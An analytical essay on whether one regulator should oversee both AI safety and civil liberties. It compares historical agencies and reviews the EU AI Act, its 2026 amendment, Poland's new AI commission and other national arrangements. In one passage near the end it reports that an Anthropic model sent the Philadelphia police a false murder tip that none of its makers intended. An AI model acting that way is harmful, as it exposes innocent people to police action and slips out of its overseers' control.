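After a disaster, the rewards reverse. If b2 jumped to 6, a regulator following the original formula would put 200 units into prevention and none into complaints. Ministers would want to know whether the disaster could happen again, and someone the police had wrongly stopped because of face recognition would have to wait. A combined regulator might therefore swing between its duties instead of always favouring the same one.

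Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest two remedies. An employer can reward the measurable task less, or not at all, so that workers have no reason to abandon the other. Parliament could apply this by not judging a combined regulator on how many complaints it closes. The employer can also give the easily measured tasks to one person and the others to someone else. Complaint handlers could then have strict targets without drawing effort away from safety testing. But Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that employers can't always separate tasks, and that this part of their model leaves out tasks that help each other.

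### Timber and owls

The US Forest Service has had trouble with a goal that is hard to measure. Congress told it in 1960 to manage the national forests for recreation and wildlife as well as timber, and in 1976 added more detailed duties to protect wildlife, soil and scenery. Logs are easy to count, but a researcher estimated in the mid-1980s that tracking one major bird species in one forest could cost over $1 million a year, according to *Too Many Things to Do* (Biber, 2009).

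Logging in the national forests reached record levels in the 1980s. The Forest Service was slow to gather information about the spotted owl, which lives in the old forests that the agency was allowing companies to cut. In a 1990 survey, the agency's employees said it cared far more about timber than about its other goals.

Biber, a law professor, argues that when two of an agency's goals conflict, the agency will tend to neglect the one that is harder to measure. This can happen even if the agency's staff want what Congress wants and no industry has captured them.

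Outside pressure improved the owl's position. Under the Endangered Species Act, the Forest Service must consult a separate wildlife agency about projects that may harm a threatened species, and citizens can sue if either agency breaks the law. After a series of lawsuits, logging fell sharply and the Service spent more on wildlife research. Biber thinks combining a second agency with citizens' lawsuits is probably the most effective way to make an agency take a neglected goal seriously, although it is slow and expensive.

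Biber acknowledges that congressional budget committees and President Reagan were pressing the Forest Service for more timber. The Service may have given them what they wanted, so its history doesn't prove that measurement was the problem. Either explanation is bad news for a combined regulator. A law that lists two goals will not protect the less visible one if the people who set the budget care mainly about the other.

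### Carrigan's comparison of 144 agencies

Individual cases can mislead, because people remember the agencies that failed. Carrigan's dissertation, *Structured to Fail?* (2012), compared 144 US federal agencies. Between 2002 and 2008, the White House budget office scored 1,062 government programmes on how well they met their goals. Carrigan averaged these scores for each agency, giving larger programmes more weight.

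| Kind of agency | Number of agencies | Average score out of 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Regulation only | 11 | 63.3 |
| No regulation | 95 | 56.2 |
| Regulation and other work | 38 | 47.9 |

The mixed agencies scored 9 points below all the others taken together. If the two groups really performed alike, a gap that large would appear by chance less than 2% of the time. After Carrigan adjusted for funding and for either the agency's political leanings or the department it belonged to, the gap was about 9.5 points, a fifth of the mixed agencies' average score.

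On the dissertation's averages, mixed agencies scored 24% lower than pure regulators and 15% lower than agencies that do not regulate. A review of the book for the Cato Institute reports that they scored 32% and 17% lower, but those percentages match how far the other two groups scored above the mixed agencies.

Mixed agencies did about equally badly at both jobs, averaging 49.0 for their regulatory programmes and 48.2 for the rest. Under the multitask model, we would expect them to do well at one job and badly at the other, so neglect of one in favour of the other can't be the main explanation for their poor performance.

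Carrigan also tested whether staff were confused about their agency's purpose. At mixed agencies, 29% of employees strongly agreed that they knew how their work related to their agency's goals, compared with 32% elsewhere. This small difference explained only part of the gap in performance. His later study, *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018), gives a more convincing explanation, that agencies with many programmes struggle largely because they have to take conflicting stances towards the same people or organisations. For example, an agency might support a company with one programme and restrain it with another.

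The scores came from President George W. Bush's budget office, which rated agencies with conservative leanings more highly. The political difference between the Labor and Interior departments accounted for about 11 points, slightly more than the effect of mixing jobs. Carrigan allowed for political leanings, but such a large bias makes the scores less trustworthy. The results could also mislead if Congress gives mixed jobs to agencies whose work is unusually hard, because splitting the jobs would then not raise performance.

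The comparison also doesn't directly cover a combined AI regulator. A body that only regulated, for both safety and civil liberties, would belong with the 11 pure regulators, which scored highest. The finding about conflicting stances is more useful. A combined regulator's two duties are mostly compatible when it deals with AI companies but conflict when it deals with users, so Carrigan's evidence suggests it would have more difficulty monitoring users than inspecting companies.

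### The Atomic Energy Commission

In 1954 Congress gave the US Atomic Energy Commission three jobs. It had to continue making nuclear weapons, encourage private companies to build nuclear power stations, and protect the public from the stations' radiation hazards. A history published by its successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes these jobs as "in many respects inseparable and incompatible". The commission gave most of its attention and money to weapons and promotion, according to a second NRC history, and gradually lost the public's confidence in its safety work.

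The commission first tried to solve the problem internally. In 1961 it put regulation under its own director, separate from the general manager who ran the rest, and in 1963 it moved the regulators to a different site. Ten years later it asked Congress for a full legal separation. Congress agreed in *Public Law 93-438* (1974), which declares the separation to be in the public interest. The NRC opened in January 1975. The development work went to another new agency, which became part of the Department of Energy in 1977 (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025).

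Separate offices were not enough while the same commissioners led both sides, and legal separation did not change attitudes at once. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island power station in 1979, a presidential commission found that some of the old enthusiasm for promoting nuclear power still influenced the NRC, many of whose staff had come from the Atomic Energy Commission.

Later critics made the opposite complaint, that a regulator responsible only for safety had little reason to consider whether anyone could afford to build a reactor. Congress acted on this complaint in 2024, fifty years after the split, when it told the NRC to rewrite its mission so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit nuclear power.

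### The Minerals Management Service

On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and released several million barrels of oil into the Gulf of Mexico. The Minerals Management Service regulated safety on such rigs, leased seabed to oil companies and collected the government's revenue from them. About a month after the explosion the Interior Secretary, Ken Salazar, announced that he would break up the agency because it had "three distinct and conflicting missions". By October 2011 three new bodies had replaced it.

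Carrigan thinks Salazar's explanation was too simple. The revenue staff worked in a largely separate organisation from the staff who dealt with offshore drilling, so collecting money is unlikely to have distracted the safety inspectors. The leasing and safety staff did work closely together, but the government had created the Minerals Management Service in 1982 partly because the two agencies that previously shared this work had failed to coordinate it.

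The closeness did make it easier for drilling to take priority over safety, but Carrigan argues that this happened mainly because politicians and the public wanted more oil. The Cato Institute's review describes how a 1995 law encouraged the agency to lease more of the deep seabed and bring in more money. President Obama and members of Congress generally praised the agency until the explosion.

If Carrigan is right, a separate safety agency under the same politicians might have been lax too. But its head would have had no leasing work to protect and could have objected in public. Carrigan nevertheless warns against rushing to reorganise an agency after a disaster, in Policy Perspectives' *Q&A with Dr. Christopher Carrigan on Regulation* (2018). Salazar announced the break-up while the well was still leaking and before investigators had established what had gone wrong.

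The Atomic Energy Commission and the Minerals Management Service both had reasons to want the industries they regulated to grow. Guarding safety and civil liberties would not give an AI regulator such a reason, so these cases are mainly a warning against also asking it to attract AI investment.

### Protecting banks and their customers

Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA) is a closer precedent because both of its duties were protective. From 2001 to 2013 it had to make sure that banks were sound and that they treated customers fairly. Bank failures are rare but can wreck an economy, whereas unfair treatment is common and produces a steady flow of complaints. A combined AI regulator would face a similar mix of rare, severe harms and common ones.

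The FSA did badly at keeping banks sound. In September 2007 customers queued to withdraw their money from Northern Rock, in the first run on a British bank for more than a century, and a year later the government had to rescue much larger banks. The FSA's chairman, Adair Turner, concluded in a 2009 review that, with hindsight, it had focused too much on how banks treated customers and too little on whether the banks were sound. The multitask model would predict this imbalance in the quiet years before a crisis.

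But customers did not do well either. While the FSA was in charge, banks sold huge numbers of insurance policies to borrowers who did not need them or could never have claimed on them. The banks later paid about £38 billion in compensation. Like Carrigan's mixed agencies, the FSA did poorly at both jobs.

Its structure was only one of the causes. The United States divided financial supervision among many agencies and still failed to prevent the crisis. Regulators in both countries had also trusted banks to manage their own risks, and a different structure would not have changed that belief.

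In April 2013 two bodies replaced the FSA. The Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, makes sure that banks and insurers are sound, and the Financial Conduct Authority protects customers. Their duties can still conflict, since a bank that compensates its customers has less money to absorb losses. Legislators decided in advance that soundness would take priority in serious cases. The law lets the Prudential Regulation Authority stop the Financial Conduct Authority from acting if, for example, the action would threaten the stability of the financial system.

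The results since then are mixed. British banks came through the pandemic without a crisis, but the split was not the only reason, because governments around the world had made banks hold more capital after 2008. Giving the Financial Conduct Authority one main job, with no bank rescues to distract it, made it clear who was responsible for failures, but the authority still failed some customers badly. London Capital & Finance collapsed in January 2019 owing about £237 million to some 11,600 investors, and an independent inquiry found that the authority had not supervised the firm effectively.

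In the United States, the Federal Reserve neglected customers instead. In 1994 Congress gave it the power to ban unfair mortgage lending, but the Fed did not issue broad rules until July 2008, after the housing market had collapsed. Its leaders' reputations depended mainly on interest rates and inflation. In 2010 Congress moved consumer protection to a new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

The British and American examples suggest that a combined AI regulator could neglect either duty. Which duty it favoured might depend largely on its first staff. If most of them came from AI laboratories, people would probably earn promotion through safety work. If most came from a data protection authority, they might earn it by handling complaints.

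### Reasons to join two missions anyway

Two missions may need the same information. When Congress considered taking bank supervision away from the Federal Reserve in 2010, the Fed's chairman, Ben Bernanke, and others objected that supervising banks gave the Fed data for setting interest rates and helped it decide when to lend to a bank in trouble. Opponents feared that the Fed would set interest rates to protect struggling banks and so hide its own mistakes as their supervisor. Congress let the Fed keep supervising banks but created a vice chairman for supervision to give that role more prominence.

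Shared information is a strong reason to combine the two missions for AI too, because safety and civil liberties inspectors would often need the same test results and scarce experts. Separate agencies can share files, but they don't always do it well, as the two that handled offshore oil before 1982 showed.

Carrigan has developed this argument into a formal model in *Clarity or collaboration* (2017). The model shows that competing missions harm an agency's work, but that separating them can be worse if the tasks behind them need coordination. The usual remedies inside an agency also have drawbacks. Ranking the missions can lead staff to neglect the lower one, and separating the staff who work on each can stop them from coordinating, according to *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance*.

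Biber similarly argues that it would be silly to have separate agencies for logging, mining, grazing and recreation in the same public forest, because they would constantly get in each other's way. The government would need another agency to coordinate them, and that agency would have all the conflicting goals. An AI model is a little like the forest, since an order to halt or change it affects both the danger it poses and the people who use it.

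A single body is also easier to hold responsible. When Northern Rock got into trouble, the FSA, the Bank of England and the Treasury shared responsibility for financial stability, and a parliamentary committee later criticised them for lacking clear leadership. If an AI model caused a disaster after a safety agency had asked for a halt and a rights agency had objected, each agency could blame the other.

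Supporters of joining the two missions also say that one body can weigh conflicting goals, whereas separate agencies may block each other. The Port of Oakland in California needed to dredge part of San Francisco Bay to expand. Several agencies, each with its own narrow goal, had the power to refuse permission. Biber describes how years of environmental reviews, lawsuits and arguments failed to settle whether and how the dredging could go ahead. A regulator could not take that long to decide what to do about a dangerous AI model. A single body is more likely to reach a decision, but the public would see the trade-off only if the law required the regulator to publish both sides' advice.

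Finally, a powerful agency can protect an unpopular mission. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau is formally part of the Federal Reserve, but it has its own director, whom the president can dismiss. In February 2025 its acting director told the staff to stop almost all work. The president could not have stopped consumer protection staff at the Fed itself so easily, because the law protects the Fed's governors from dismissal at will. But when consumer protection was the Fed's job, it made little use of its power over unfair mortgages. Civil liberties would benefit from similar protection in a safety regulator only if somebody could force the regulator to act on them, as environmental groups did for the owl by going to court.

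## How AI law divides safety and rights today

Few legislators have tried to make one independent body responsible for both AI safety and civil liberties. The EU's AI Act divides these responsibilities among four kinds of supervisor. Outside the EU, the institutes that test AI models for catastrophic risk mostly cannot give companies orders. Poland has come closer than most to a combined regulator, but the independent office it planned became a commission whose staff work for a ministry.

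### Who supervises what under the AI Act

The AI Act has applied in stages since February 2025. It bans a few uses of AI, such as most software that reads employees' emotions. It sets stricter requirements for high-risk systems, which include tools that rank job applicants, assess borrowers or help the police weigh evidence. Separate rules cover general-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT.

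| Supervisor | What it supervises | What it can do under the AI Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Office, part of the European Commission | General-purpose models, and many products that their developers build on them | Demand information, test models, restrict or recall them, and fine a model's developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Market surveillance authorities, at least one per country | Most other AI systems | Inspect and fine companies, and order systems off the market |
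| Fundamental rights authorities, such as equality bodies and ombudsmen | High-risk systems that affect the rights they protect | Obtain documents and ask for a technical test, but not fine a company or stop a system |
| European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) | AI that EU institutions use | Fine an institution up to €1.5 million |

One model can involve all four bodies. OpenAI develops both ChatGPT and the model behind it, so the AI Office supervises both. If a Polish firm built a recruitment tool on the same model, Poland's market surveillance authority would supervise the tool. A Polish rights body that suspected that the tool was rejecting women unfairly could ask for the tool's documentation. If the European Parliament used the tool to hire its own staff, the EDPS would supervise that use.

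The AI Office has extra powers over models with "systemic risk". The law presumes a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must then test the model for dangers, reduce them, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

This gives the AI Office a legal remit something like a combined regulator's, because the law defines systemic risk to include harm to fundamental rights as well as to public health and safety. In practice, the work focuses more on safety. A code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply, lists four risks they must always assess: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Developers should also consider risks to fundamental rights, but the four mandatory risks do not include discrimination or surveillance.

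The AI Act's strictest rule on independence applies where the state uses AI. For high-risk systems in policing, border control and the courts, a country must choose as supervisor either its data protection authority or another body that meets the same conditions of independence. For other systems, the Act only requires authorities to act "independently, impartially and without bias". It does not apply to systems used solely for defence or national security, so intelligence agencies fall outside it, much as they do with the GDPR.

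### More power for the AI Office, more time for companies

In July 2026 legislators amended the AI Act before most of its rules on high-risk systems had taken effect. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives the AI Office sole responsibility for AI systems whose developer, or another company in the same corporate group, also made the underlying model, and for AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. Exceptions to the first category include systems for critical infrastructure and the courts, and AI that police forces or banks provide.

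The AI Office can enter these companies' premises, copy their records, question their staff and seal their offices during an inspection. It also becomes responsible for checking some high-risk systems before they go on sale, although it must delegate the tests to approved private bodies. Since AI in regulated products is an exception, these checks will mainly cover biometric systems such as face recognition.

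National authorities lose some control in return. If the Polish authority suspects that ChatGPT breaks the AI Act, it must send the AI Office a reasoned request. The AI Office then has four months to say whether it will act, though it can answer sooner. An authority may be able to wait that long over a badly labelled product, but not if it thinks a model is helping someone attack hospitals.

Article 77 of the AI Act originally let fundamental rights authorities ask a company directly for the documents it keeps under the Act. They must now ask the market surveillance authority, which has to answer "without undue delay". The change saves companies from answering several bodies, and rights authorities keep any power they have under other laws to approach a company themselves. But an equality body with no such power depends on the market surveillance authority's willingness to help, and that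 authority may have approved of the system in question.

The regulation also moved several dates.

| Rules | Original date | Date now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High-risk uses, such as recruitment, credit and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or of children | None | 2 December 2026 |
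| AI Office's power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

Legislators said they delayed the rules because the technical standards and the national authorities were late. At the start of 2026, only nine of the 27 member states had officially named their authorities, according to *Building a centralised national AI authority*, a study by the European think tank interface. Governments that were slow to appoint a supervisor therefore contributed to the delay, which gave companies another 16 months without the rules.

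The new timetable favours safety over rights. The AI Office could enforce the rules on dangerous models from August 2026, but the AI Act will not require developers of recruitment tools to check them for bias until the end of 2027. The delay also weakens Article 77, which lets rights authorities request documents that the Act requires, because developers of high-risk systems do not yet have to produce most of them. The GDPR and anti-discrimination laws still apply.

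By contrast, the new ban on sexual images covers both tools built to make them and general image generators whose developers haven't taken reasonable precautions to prevent them. Legislators added it in the months after X users made such images with Grok, which shows they could act quickly on a rights problem once the victims were visible.

### What the data protection authorities had warned of

On 20 January 2026, the EDPB and the EDPS gave a joint opinion on the Commission's proposal. They supported simpler rules but warned that some of the changes would weaken people's protection. Under one change, developers who decide for themselves that a system in a high-risk category is not high-risk would no longer have to enter it in a public database. The two bodies objected that this would tempt developers to claim the exemption too often.

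They also wanted tighter limits on using sensitive data, such as people's ethnicity or health, to test systems for bias. They asked legislators not to give the AI Office authority over systems that the EDPS supervises, and to involve data protection authorities in regulatory sandboxes, where companies try out new AI under supervision. They were also concerned about the delay to the high-risk rules while AI was changing so fast.

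The final text meets many of these points. Developers must still register the systems they exempt, though with less information. They may use sensitive data to look for bias only where this is "strictly necessary". The EDPS still supervises EU institutions, and data protection authorities have a role in the sandboxes. But the authorities did better at protecting their own powers than at preventing delay, as the high-risk rules were still postponed by a year or more.

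### The AI Office inside the Commission

The AI Office is part of the Commission's department for digital policy. Its head answers to the Commission's leadership, which also negotiates trade with the United States and wants Europe to catch up in AI. Article 52 of the GDPR protects data protection commissioners from instructions, but the AI Act gives the head of the AI Office no such protection.

The AI Office also promotes the technology it regulates. The Commission organised it into five units in 2024. One dealt with regulation and compliance, another with safety, and the other three supported research, innovation and socially useful applications. Carrigan's finding about agencies that support a company with one programme and restrain it with another applies more directly to the Office than to a body with only protective duties.

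By 2025 the AI Office had more than 125 staff, spread over all of these tasks. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises only one area of law, had 295 at the end of that year. The comparison is rough, because the AI Office oversees a small number of model developers and answers far fewer members of the public. But Regulation 2026/1744 gives it many more products to supervise, and it can now receive complaints about them. The regulation says that the office "shall be allocated adequate resources", but this does not override the budgetary procedure, so it guarantees no particular sum. The preamble calls more specifically for enough permanent staff with technical expertise, which matters because an office that relied on temporary contracts would keep losing the people it had trained.

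Developers of new general-purpose models have had to follow the rules since August 2025. During the first year, the AI Office could not fine them, and it concentrated on the code of practice and informal work with the companies that signed. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, while Meta refused. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, not the chapters on transparency and copyright. It did so about half a year before the scandal over Grok's images.

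The AI Office's enforcement powers were only four months old at the beginning of December 2026, too new to judge. Large cross-border GDPR cases have usually taken years to reach a fine, so an investigation that began in August would normally still be at an early stage. Models on the market before August 2025 also have until August 2027 to comply. The AI Office's ability to prevent harm will be tested when it first has to restrict a model before anyone has been hurt, perhaps against the wishes of a government the Commission is negotiating with.

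### Poland's plan for an independent office

Most countries have given market surveillance under the AI Act to existing bodies. Poland created a new body, the Commission for the Development and Safety of Artificial Intelligence (KRiBSI), which is its only market surveillance authority under the Act.

In September 2025, Poland's digital ministry proposed that a commission make the decisions and a separate office do the daily work. The office would have its own budget and 100 staff by 2027. The ministry argued that Poland had too few AI specialists to spread across many regulators, which would compete to hire them. It also thought a separate office would best protect the commission's independence.

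The finance ministry objected that the AI Act does not require a new agency. It first suggested giving the work to a unit within the digital ministry, and later to the telecoms regulator. The digital ministry then submitted two versions of the bill, one with the independent office and one without, according to interface. The government chose the version without it, and in February 2026 a committee of ministers approved a draft in which the ministry would supply the staff.

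| Stage | Cost over ten years | Change from the first plan | Who employs the staff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plan of September 2025 | 448 million zloty (€105 million) | | An independent office |
| Draft of February 2026 | About 278 million zloty (€65 million) | 38% less | The digital ministry |
| Law of July 2026 | At most 248 million zloty (€58 million) | 45% less | The digital ministry |

The last row adds up the yearly spending limits in the law the president signed in July, published in the official journal, Dziennik Ustaw, as *Ustawa z dnia 3 lipca 2026 r. o systemach sztucznej inteligencji* (2026). Some of the fall is because the total includes only part of 2026. For 2027, a full year, the first plan provided 43.6 million zloty and the law allows 23.7 million, or 46% less. If each employee cost as much as in the first plan, that would pay for about 54 people instead of 100. The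 real number may be higher, because sharing the ministry's offices and administrators should save some money.

The finance ministry had a fair point about money, since a small commission does not need its own payroll department and a new agency can spend its first year equipping its office and writing job descriptions. But the spending limits then rise by only about 3% a year until 2035, while new cases at Ireland's Data Protection Commission rose by 45% in a single year. If the Polish commission overspends, its chair must cut the cost of its work, and the digital minister monitors whether the chair does so.

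### A protected chair with borrowed staff

The law protects the commission's chair well. The Sejm, the lower house of parliament, appoints the chair for five years with the Senate's consent, and nobody may serve more than two terms. The two houses can remove the chair only on listed grounds, such as a criminal conviction, a long illness or a breach of conflict-of-interest rules. The chair may not belong to a political party or own shares in a company the commission supervises.

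The staff have much less protection. An earlier draft gave the chair sole control over personnel decisions in the ministry unit that serves the commission. The government removed this in February 2026 and left those decisions with the ministry's director general, a civil servant, who would "cooperate" with the chair. The final law also lists cooperation with the director general among the chair's tasks. It declares ministry employees independent when they work on the commission's behalf, but the ministry still decides their promotions.

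In 2012, the Court of Justice ruled against a similar arrangement at Austria's data protection authority. That ruling concerned data protection law, and the AI Act's general requirement of independence is looser. The Polish arrangement is harder to defend for police systems, where the AI Act requires the same independence as data protection law, including control over staff. If a police face recognition system misidentified someone, that person might therefore have a good argument that the commission was not a lawful supervisor.

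The minister also has smaller means of influence. If the chair dies or parliament removes the chair, the minister chooses which of the two deputies takes over until parliament appoints a successor. Ministry employees will gather much of the evidence for the commission's decisions, though only the commission can issue them.

### Who votes on rights?

The commission has seven members: the chair, two deputies and one member each from the competition and consumer authority, the financial regulator, the broadcasting council and the telecoms regulator. It decides by simple majority, with at least five members present. The fundamental rights authorities may attend meetings but cannot vote. The data protection authority has no seat either, although its president names one of the five people who select candidates for deputy chair.

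An earlier draft of the law would also have put a representative of the national ombudsman on that panel. In a letter to the ministry, the ombudsman's office warned that it might later have to examine complaints about a selection it had helped to make (RPO, 2026). The final law leaves the representative off the panel. The objection was sound, and it shows why rights bodies cannot simply join every new regulator, because a body loses some of its value as an outside check when it takes part in the decision.

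Consumer protection gives ordinary people some representation on the commission, but no voting member's main job is to protect privacy, equality or fair procedure. The law also excludes the intelligence services. The prime minister, or a minister who coordinates those services, checks how they use AI, so the government supervises its own most secret surveillance.

Poland's commission also has "development" in its name. The law requires it to support the competitiveness of the economy as well as counter threats to the safety of AI systems and enforce the AI Act. It will run a regulatory sandbox and share examples of good practice by companies. The Atomic Energy Commission also had to promote the industry it regulated. The conflict is milder for Poland's commission because it does not have to develop AI itself, but it will advise companies and then punish some of them.

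One of the commission's services could also crowd out its other work. For 150 zloty, about €35, a company can describe a planned product, give its view of how the law applies and ask whether the commission agrees. The commission has 30 days to answer, or 60 in a complicated case. If it misses the deadline, the law treats it as having agreed with the company. In Rzeczpospolita's *Od dziś nowe prawo dla AI w Polsce* (2026), the lawyer Gabriela Bar said this might be among the most practical parts of the law, since companies often struggle to apply general rules to a particular product.

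She is probably right, and the commission will publish its answers with the names removed so that other companies can learn from them. But a short-staffed commission would have a strong reason to answer companies before doing anything else, because it can postpone an inspection until next month, while missing a deadline commits it to a view it never examined. The commission can correct a faulty opinion later, but a company that relied on the opinion must not suffer for doing so.

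In urgent cases, the law lets the commission weigh the likely harm to life, health, safety or fundamental rights and then make a decision take effect immediately. The same power covers both kinds of harm that a combined regulator would have to prevent.

### Is the Polish commission working?

In *Apel o jawny wybór przewodniczącego KRiBSI* (2026), an appeal dated 10 September, the transparency group Sieć Obywatelska Watchdog and 21 other organisations called for a public list of candidates for chair and a public hearing. They got the hearing, but Łozińska (2026) reported in *Kto pokieruje polskim nadzorem nad sztuczną inteligencją?* that a day after the appeal there was only one candidate, Pamela Krzypkowska, a deputy director in the digital ministry. The Sejm elected her on 18 September by 271 votes to 24, with 140 abstentions.

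Krzypkowska has the technical background that many regulators lack. She studied mathematics, computer science and philosophy and once worked for Microsoft. At the ministry she was responsible for PLLuM, a Polish language model, and for building two AI computing centres, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Sejm* (2026). She may therefore have to judge systems that other public bodies have built on PLLuM, with staff who come from the same ministry. The public hearing made her selection more open than Niamh Sweeney's in Ireland, but senators had no other candidate to compare her with.

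Her first plans favour rights. She told senators she wanted early inspections of software that reads emotions at work and of apps that "undress" people in photographs, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Pierwsze kontrole sztucznej inteligencji już w planie* (2026). She later added the labelling of deepfakes (realistic images or recordings made with AI). All three concern harms people already suffer, and the law already bans the first two or requires companies to prevent them.

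She is more sceptical about catastrophic risk. In the Rzeczpospolita interview *Szefowa Komisji ds. AI* (2026), she called talk of AI agents taking control a clear case of anthropomorphism, because people write the agents and should be responsible for what the agents do. She also said that companies profit from fear, since a company that says it must halt its own model makes the model sound powerful. She wants to focus on present risks, such as software that decides who gets a job.

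She makes a good point about responsibility, and companies do sometimes profit from alarming claims. But it doesn't follow that agents will do only what their makers intend. Anthropic's staff were responsible for the model that sent the Philadelphia police a false murder tip, and none of them had meant it to. Her scepticism matters less than it would in a full combined regulator, because the AI Office supervises the most dangerous models. But if one person had held both jobs, the safety staff might have struggled to get money for tests.

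The commission has held its first meeting, opened online services and begun recruiting for a council of outside advisers, according to its website, KRiBSI. People can submit complaints there, and companies can ask for opinions. The complaints procedure took effect on 28 October, but the first complaints were arriving a month earlier. Deputy digital minister Dariusz Standerski had said in July that the ministry would still be hiring the commission's staff in the first months, as Rzeczpospolita's *Skargi na AI i piaskownice dla firm* (2026) reported. It is still unknown how the commission treats a powerful company or a ministry.

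### Lithuania, Ireland and Italy

Lithuania also has a single market surveillance authority, its communications regulator. Because the regulator already had offices, lawyers and inspectors, this choice avoided the argument about creating a new agency. However, its experience is with telephone networks rather than recruitment tools or medical software. The data protection inspectorate and the equality ombudsperson remain responsible for people's rights.

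interface counted 17 countries that had chosen or proposed to divide the work. Germany and Hungary named two authorities each, Sweden 11 and France 14. A bank regulator that already inspects a bank's lending knows what an unfair loan looks like, which a general AI regulator would have to learn. The drawback is the one that Poland's digital ministry feared, because 14 bodies cannot all hire good AI testers.

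Ireland tries to solve this problem with a coordinating office. In September 2025 it named 13 existing bodies as market surveillance authorities, including the Data Protection Commission (DPC), and announced a National AI Office for August 2026. The office would lend the other bodies technical experts, run a regulatory sandbox and deal with the EU's institutions, but it would have no power to inspect or fine anyone. Nine Irish bodies, including the DPC, the human rights commission and the ombudsman for children, are fundamental rights authorities. The DPC therefore has both kinds of power over some AI systems, in addition to its powers under the GDPR. The design's success will depend mostly on whether the 13 bodies ask the office for help and follow its advice, since it cannot make them do so.

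In a law of September 2025, Italy's parliament chose the National Cybersecurity Agency to supervise AI. The data protection authority had been an obvious candidate, since it had asked for the role and had blocked ChatGPT and DeepSeek within days. A separate government agency for digital services approves the private bodies that test AI systems, and financial regulators supervise AI in their own sector.

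A cybersecurity agency probably has more people who can examine a system for weaknesses than a data protection authority does. But Italy's cybersecurity agency answers to the prime minister, who appoints its director, and it works with the police and the intelligence services, so it would be in an awkward position if it had to rule that one of them had misused face recognition. The data protection authority keeps its powers under the GDPR and can still stop a chatbot that misuses personal data. Italy has in effect given the safety job to the government and left the rights job with an independent body, and each can act without the other's permission.

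### Britain, Brazil and South Korea

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would concentrate on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Until then, the institute had also studied AI's effects on society. No law had given it that wider remit, so the government could narrow it with an announcement.

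The change may have made the institute better at its main task, since model testers are scarce and other bodies deal with discrimination. Britain's data protection authority and its Equality and Human Rights Commission still protect people's rights, but neither routinely tests the most advanced models before release. A bias that only such tests could reveal may now go unnoticed for longer. A government could drop a combined regulator's rights work just as quickly unless the law required it.

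Brazil's Senate passed a bill in December 2024 that would have the country's data protection authority, the ANPD, coordinate AI regulation. The ANPD would set general rules and supervise areas that no other regulator covers, while the banking, health and telecoms regulators would keep supervising their own sectors. The bill would also ban some uses of AI and require developers of powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks.

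The ANPD has shown that it can act quickly. In July 2024 it ordered Meta to stop training AI on Brazilians' posts, and it lifted the order about two months later, after Meta agreed to tell users more and make it easier to object. But that experience is in privacy, and the authority would have to recruit people who could test whether a model gives help with weapons. If the bill becomes law in this form, Brazil will provide the best evidence yet on whether a data protection authority can become a combined regulator.

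South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. The science ministry both enforces it and promotes the country's AI industry. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce risks, but the highest fine is 30 million won (less than €20,000), and the ministry promised at least a year without fines. A state-funded safety institute does research and testing but cannot punish anyone. Protecting rights falls mainly to the independent Personal Information Protection Commission, which had DeepSeek's app withdrawn from Korean app stores in February 2025. The commission therefore has a better record of stopping AI products than the ministry does.

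### California and New York

Two American states have laws about catastrophic risk from the most advanced models. California's took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish how they manage such risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Only the attorney general can sue a company for breaking the law, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

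New York's law takes effect in January 2027. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee developers, who will have 72 hours to report an incident. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company that earns billions, these penalties are much smaller than GDPR fines, which can reach 4% of turnover, so the publicity may matter more to it.

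Neither California's law nor New York's requires a company to get approval before it releases a model, and both leave civil liberties to other agencies. California has a privacy agency with its own rules on automated decisions and a civil rights department that handles discrimination by employers. In New York, the human rights division handles discrimination. Each state's attorney general can enforce both safety and civil rights laws, so the office is in some ways a small combined regulator. But an attorney general is an elected politician who mostly acts after a law has been broken and has no staff to test models.

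| Place | Who has powers over AI safety | Who mainly protects rights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU institutions and general-purpose models | AI Office for models | EDPS for EU institutions, national rights bodies for everyone else |
| Poland | The new AI commission, for most AI systems | Data protection authority and ombudsman, with the commission enforcing the AI Act's own protections |
| Lithuania | Communications regulator | Data protection inspectorate and equality ombudsperson |
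| Ireland | 13 existing authorities | Nine rights authorities, including the DPC |
| Italy | National Cybersecurity Agency | Data protection authority |
| Britain | No single body, and the AI Security Institute tests models by agreement | Data protection authority and equality commission |
| Brazil, under the Senate's bill | Data protection authority and sector regulators | The same bodies |
| South Korea | Science ministry | Personal Information Protection Commission |
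| California | Attorney general, with reports going to the emergency office | Privacy agency and civil rights department |
| New York | Attorney general and an office in the financial regulator | Human rights division and attorney general |

### Nine AI regulators among 144 bodies

An August 2026 survey of twenty jurisdictions counted 144 bodies that help govern AI, about seven per jurisdiction. Only nine (6%) were dedicated AI regulators. None of the bodies that called themselves safety or security institutes had enforcement powers.

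The count depends on what the researchers accepted as a governing body, and a long list doesn't necessarily mean weak supervision. France's 14 authorities may achieve more than a single new commission that gets half its planned budget. The finding about safety institutes is more revealing, because their staff are among the few public officials who can find out whether a model would help someone build a weapon, but if they find that it would, they can only tell the developer, a minister or the public.

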